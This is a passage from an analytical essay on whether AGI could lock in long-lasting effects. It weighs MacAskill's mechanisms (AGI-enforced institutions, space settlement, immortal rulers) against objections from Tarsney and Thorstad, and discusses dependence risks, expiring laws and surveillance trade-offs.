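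He names six developments that could produce such effects, and he thinks AGI could bring about all of them within the lifetimes of people alive now. None of them is completely secure.

| Mechanism | Why its effects could last | What could still change them |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced institutions | An AGI keeps applying the founders' rules | The AGI may come to interpret the rules differently |
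| Concentrated power | No rival is strong enough to force a change | The ruler may give up power or have a change of heart |
| Space settlement | Star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer | Owners can trade their systems, and ideas can still spread |
| Immortal beings | The same people can stay in power | They may learn from their mistakes |
| Designed beings | Each generation has the values its makers chose | The makers may leave it free to disagree |
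| Self-modification | People can make their own beliefs unshakeable | People who can still change may outcompete them |

Several of these developments would probably arrive together. MacAskill expects AI that improves itself to give one country or alliance an enormous lead. Its leaders would face many dangerous inventions and would want to secure their position, at least until things calmed down. If they could also expect to live for centuries, they would have a selfish reason to hold on to power as well as an ideological one.

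A government in this position might reach "lock-in escape velocity", using each secure period to prepare a longer one. If it faced a 10% risk of falling at every stage, it would certainly fall eventually, so it has to make each stage safer than the last. If the risk is 10% in the first stage, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, its chance of never falling is about 81%. In a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill says that, in general, a government has a chance of never falling only if its yearly risk shrinks faster than in inverse proportion to the time that has passed.

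That is the main difference from Tarsney, who kept *r* constant. He did this partly for simplicity and partly to make things hard for longtermists, but he also had good reason to doubt that risks will keep shrinking. The dangers that worry people most today were largely unimaginable a hundred years ago, so a government that has dealt with every known danger may still face new ones.

They also disagree about extinction. Tarsney suspects that reforms to values and institutions have a higher *r* than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can easily undo a reform, or make it themselves if nobody does so now. MacAskill replies that extinction has nullifying events too. If people died out but most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would eventually evolve on Earth. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would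 settle this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems. This narrows the gap between reforms and extinction prevention but doesn't close it, since a parliament can quickly repeal a law, while a replacement species might take hundreds of millions of years to appear.

MacAskill isn't confident that his six developments will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover.

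A fall of a third would still leave a great deal open. If the future could turn out only good or bad, and the odds today were even, then after such a fall somebody in 2100 could typically name the right outcome with about 79% confidence instead of 50%. MacAskill gives no calculation for the one-third figure, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement. But if he is even roughly right, the chance that AGI has very lasting effects is far higher than one in a billion billion, and worrying about it doesn't require fanaticism, though one donor's chance of changing the outcome may still be tiny.

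### Do long-run effects usually fade?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The scope of longtermism* that the long-run effects of most decisions are too small or too unpredictable to outweigh the short-run ones. Some of his evidence comes from cities that recovered from bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least.

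Possible exceptions include the slave trade, which may have permanently reduced trust and prosperity in the worst-affected parts of Africa, and the plough, which may have led to a sharper division of work between men and women. Thorstad answers that there are few such findings, that researchers dispute many of them, and that most of the causes also had enormous immediate effects. The slave trade, for example, killed or enslaved millions of people, which was enough to show that it was wrong without considering its effects on the distant future.

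MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide here. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. History could settle too, if AGI weakens the forces that brought down past regimes. This is a fair answer to the evidence from bombed cities, because nobody in those studies had the means to stop people from rebuilding, but it doesn't show that history is about to settle.

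Thorstad's other main argument, which is harder to answer, is that people often can't tell whether a lasting effect will be good or bad. The Roman destruction of Carthage helped shape Western history, and historians still can't say whether the world is better for it. If a choice is about as likely to do lasting good as lasting harm, the two possibilities largely cancel in the expected value, however long the effects last.

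Unintended effects cancel out only if good and bad ones are about equally likely. *On the prospects of longtermism*, an article in *Bioethics*, argues that it is easier to harm than to benefit, so accidental effects are more likely to be harmful. That seems plausible for a complicated system that already works well, such as a power grid, since there are many more ways to break it than to improve it. It is less obvious for medicine, where researchers have discovered useful drugs by accident. If it holds for AGI in general, unintended effects would be a reason for caution even when nobody can predict them.

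Thorstad accepts that some actions can have predictable effects on the distant future. The United States spent $70 million on a survey that mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Extinction from an impact would be permanent, astronomers are good at predicting orbits, and Congress could fund the survey. He doubts that work on AI risk meets the same standard, because the evidence is thinner and the efforts can backfire. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer. Many longtermists came to doubt that the company was a strong advocate for safety, and those on its board lost their seats after a dispute in 2023.

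Thorstad and MacAskill disagree less than they appear to, because Thorstad's claim is about most decisions and MacAskill's is about a few unusual events. A hospital's choice of AI system in 2033 will probably make no difference by 2133, but a treaty about who commands the first AGI-run army might, even though most treaties are soon forgotten.

### More predictable is not better

A fall in variance means only that the future has become easier to predict. If a good future is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, even odds give an expected value of 50. If a coin toss in 2060 decides which future happens, the variance disappears after the toss, but the expected value before it is still 50. If people had first raised the chance of the good future to 55%, the expected value would have been 55. Persistence makes it more important to influence the odds, but knowing that effects will persist isn't enough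 to work out how to do so.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a blog post otherwise fairly sympathetic to him, accepts that AGI's effects could be lasting but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether they would be good. Immortal rulers, for example, might keep old prejudices forever, or might have time to become much wiser than any mortal.

The objection is right about immortality, but MacAskill does offer some evidence. He argues that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. Those are decent reasons to expect a permanent dictatorship to be worse than a world in which many groups share power. He says much less about whether one democratic country's lead would be better than another's.

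### Distance and competition

Space settlement is the mechanism most likely to make AGI's effects outlast everything on Earth. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Whoever reached a system first might then keep it. An attacker would have to cross many light years in plain view, and at close to the speed of light even a collision with dust is like a small nuclear explosion. A defender could surround the system with dust or threaten to destroy everything worth taking.

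But distance also makes it hard for settlers to stay alike. Two settlements 1,000 light years apart need 2,000 years to exchange a question and an answer. Each could carry a copy of the same AGI with the same founding rules, but the copies would learn from different events, and nobody could compare them often enough to correct the differences. The settlements could easily become two very stable societies that disagree about nearly everything.

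A weaker form of MacAskill's argument still holds despite this. He says explicitly that ideas could still spread and change minds even if borders were secure, but he argues that the first division of the stars would strongly influence every later one. If one company's settlers take nine tenths of the galaxy, everyone else's descendants will still have only a tenth, even if the settlers' descendants never stop quarrelling among themselves.

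A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether several long-lived institutions with conflicting values would compete until natural selection decided the outcome. If so, the institutions that survived would be those best at competing, whatever their founders wanted. According to MacAskill, this would not happen if one power were dominant or defence were very easy. Without either condition, selection probably would decide the outcome, and the institutions that can't adapt would be among the first to disappear.

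### Keeping gains for a few decades

Most people who hope for AGI by 2035 want personal benefits, such as a longer life or a higher income. These gains could disappear within a generation.

Suppose that by 2035 AI systems run most of a country's clinics, and people live several years longer as a result. Each year there is a 1% chance that a war destroys the data centres, a 2% chance that the foreign company supplying the systems fails or withdraws them after the country's doctors have lost the habit of working without them, and a 3% chance that the owners raise prices until most patients can't afford treatment. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 6% a year, so the better healthcare lasts about 17 years on average.

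In Tarsney's model, the first event of this kind permanently ends the difference. A real country can recover, and how quickly it recovers matters a great deal. The figures below are the long-run share of time that the country has its better clinics.

| Yearly risk of losing them | If recovery takes 5 years | If recovery takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 77% | 25% |
| 3% | 87% | 40% |

Recovering in five years instead of fifty helps far more than halving the risk of a loss. Dependence is therefore the most worrying of the three threats, because it raises that risk and also slows recovery. The bombed cities in Thorstad's evidence still had people who knew how to lay bricks and run a shop, but a country that has closed its medical schools would have to train teachers before it could train doctors.

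War may also do political damage that lasts longer than the physical damage. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that a catastrophe short of extinction could destroy existing democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and less willing to cooperate. He thinks the world is probably more democratic today than it would be if history ran again. If so, a country that rebuilt its cities in ten years might take much longer to restore elections. AI could add to the danger by enabling new weapons, including huge drone swarms and entirely artificial viruses.

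If ownership is concentrated, most people can lose their share of wealth while total wealth keeps growing. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A company or country that collected even a small part of the rest could outgrow all its rivals without using force, and MacAskill thinks that at present whoever seized such resources first would probably keep them. Other people could still benefit through taxes or shares, but only if their governments had the power to require it, and that power may already have weakened if the state no longer needs people's work.

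### Easy to undo or hard to lose

People want the harms from AGI to be reversible and the benefits to be permanent. But an arrangement that makes the harms easy to undo usually makes the benefits easy to undo too, and nobody knows in advance which laws will turn out to be mistakes.

MacAskill leans towards keeping options open. He proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because, he wrote, the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms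 were temporary.

Expiry works well if good laws are easier to renew than bad ones. Suppose a law guarantees everyone access to AI-designed medicines and has a 90% chance of renewal every 20 years. It will last 200 years on average, while a bad law with a 50% chance of renewal will last only 40. But if a few AI companies come to dominate the legislature, these odds could be reversed, so that the guarantee lasts 40 years on average and a law protecting the companies lasts 200. A permanent guarantee would be safer in that case. The risk of losing good laws can also make lock-in seem like a duty. MacAskill points out that people who value democracy may think it reckless to leave fascists a chance to abolish it. Fascists could use the same argument to justify making their own rule permanent.

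An expiry date also doesn't help if the changes made before it can't be undone. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty signed now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could help to write later. A temporary treaty answers this objection only if it delays settlement, because nobody can call back ships that left before it lapsed. Giving AI systems the vote would raise a similar problem. MacAskill wants early decisions about AI rights to be temporary, since people know so little about whether such systems can suffer. But he also expects that digital beings with the vote would soon outnumber human voters. They would then decide whether to renew their own right to vote. Refusing them the vote is easier to reverse, although the delay would harm them if they do have interests of their own.

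The conflict is sharpest when protecting a benefit requires continual monitoring. If AI makes it easy to design a deadly virus, a government may need to watch laboratories, DNA orders and perhaps private messages for as long as the danger lasts. This surveillance could prevent an attack that would wipe out the gains from AI medicine, but the government could also use it to find its opponents. MacAskill lists widespread surveillance among the measures that leaders might adopt for good reasons and then use to stay in power. Courts, outside inspectors and an expiry date on the surveillance powers would all help, provided that the people being watched can still replace the government. Tarsney describes the ideal as a constitution strong enough to resist bad leaders who hold power briefly, yet flexible enough to adapt, but adds that people may not understand societies well enough to design one.

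Some benefits can last without continued protection. If the inventors of a vaccine publish the recipe and train people in many countries to make it, a war or bankruptcy is unlikely to destroy it, and nobody gains power over anyone else. Knowledge like this is much easier to protect than a service that one company runs. Publication protects the vaccine because nobody can take the recipe back, but for the same reason it would be disastrous to publish an AI model that can design the virus.
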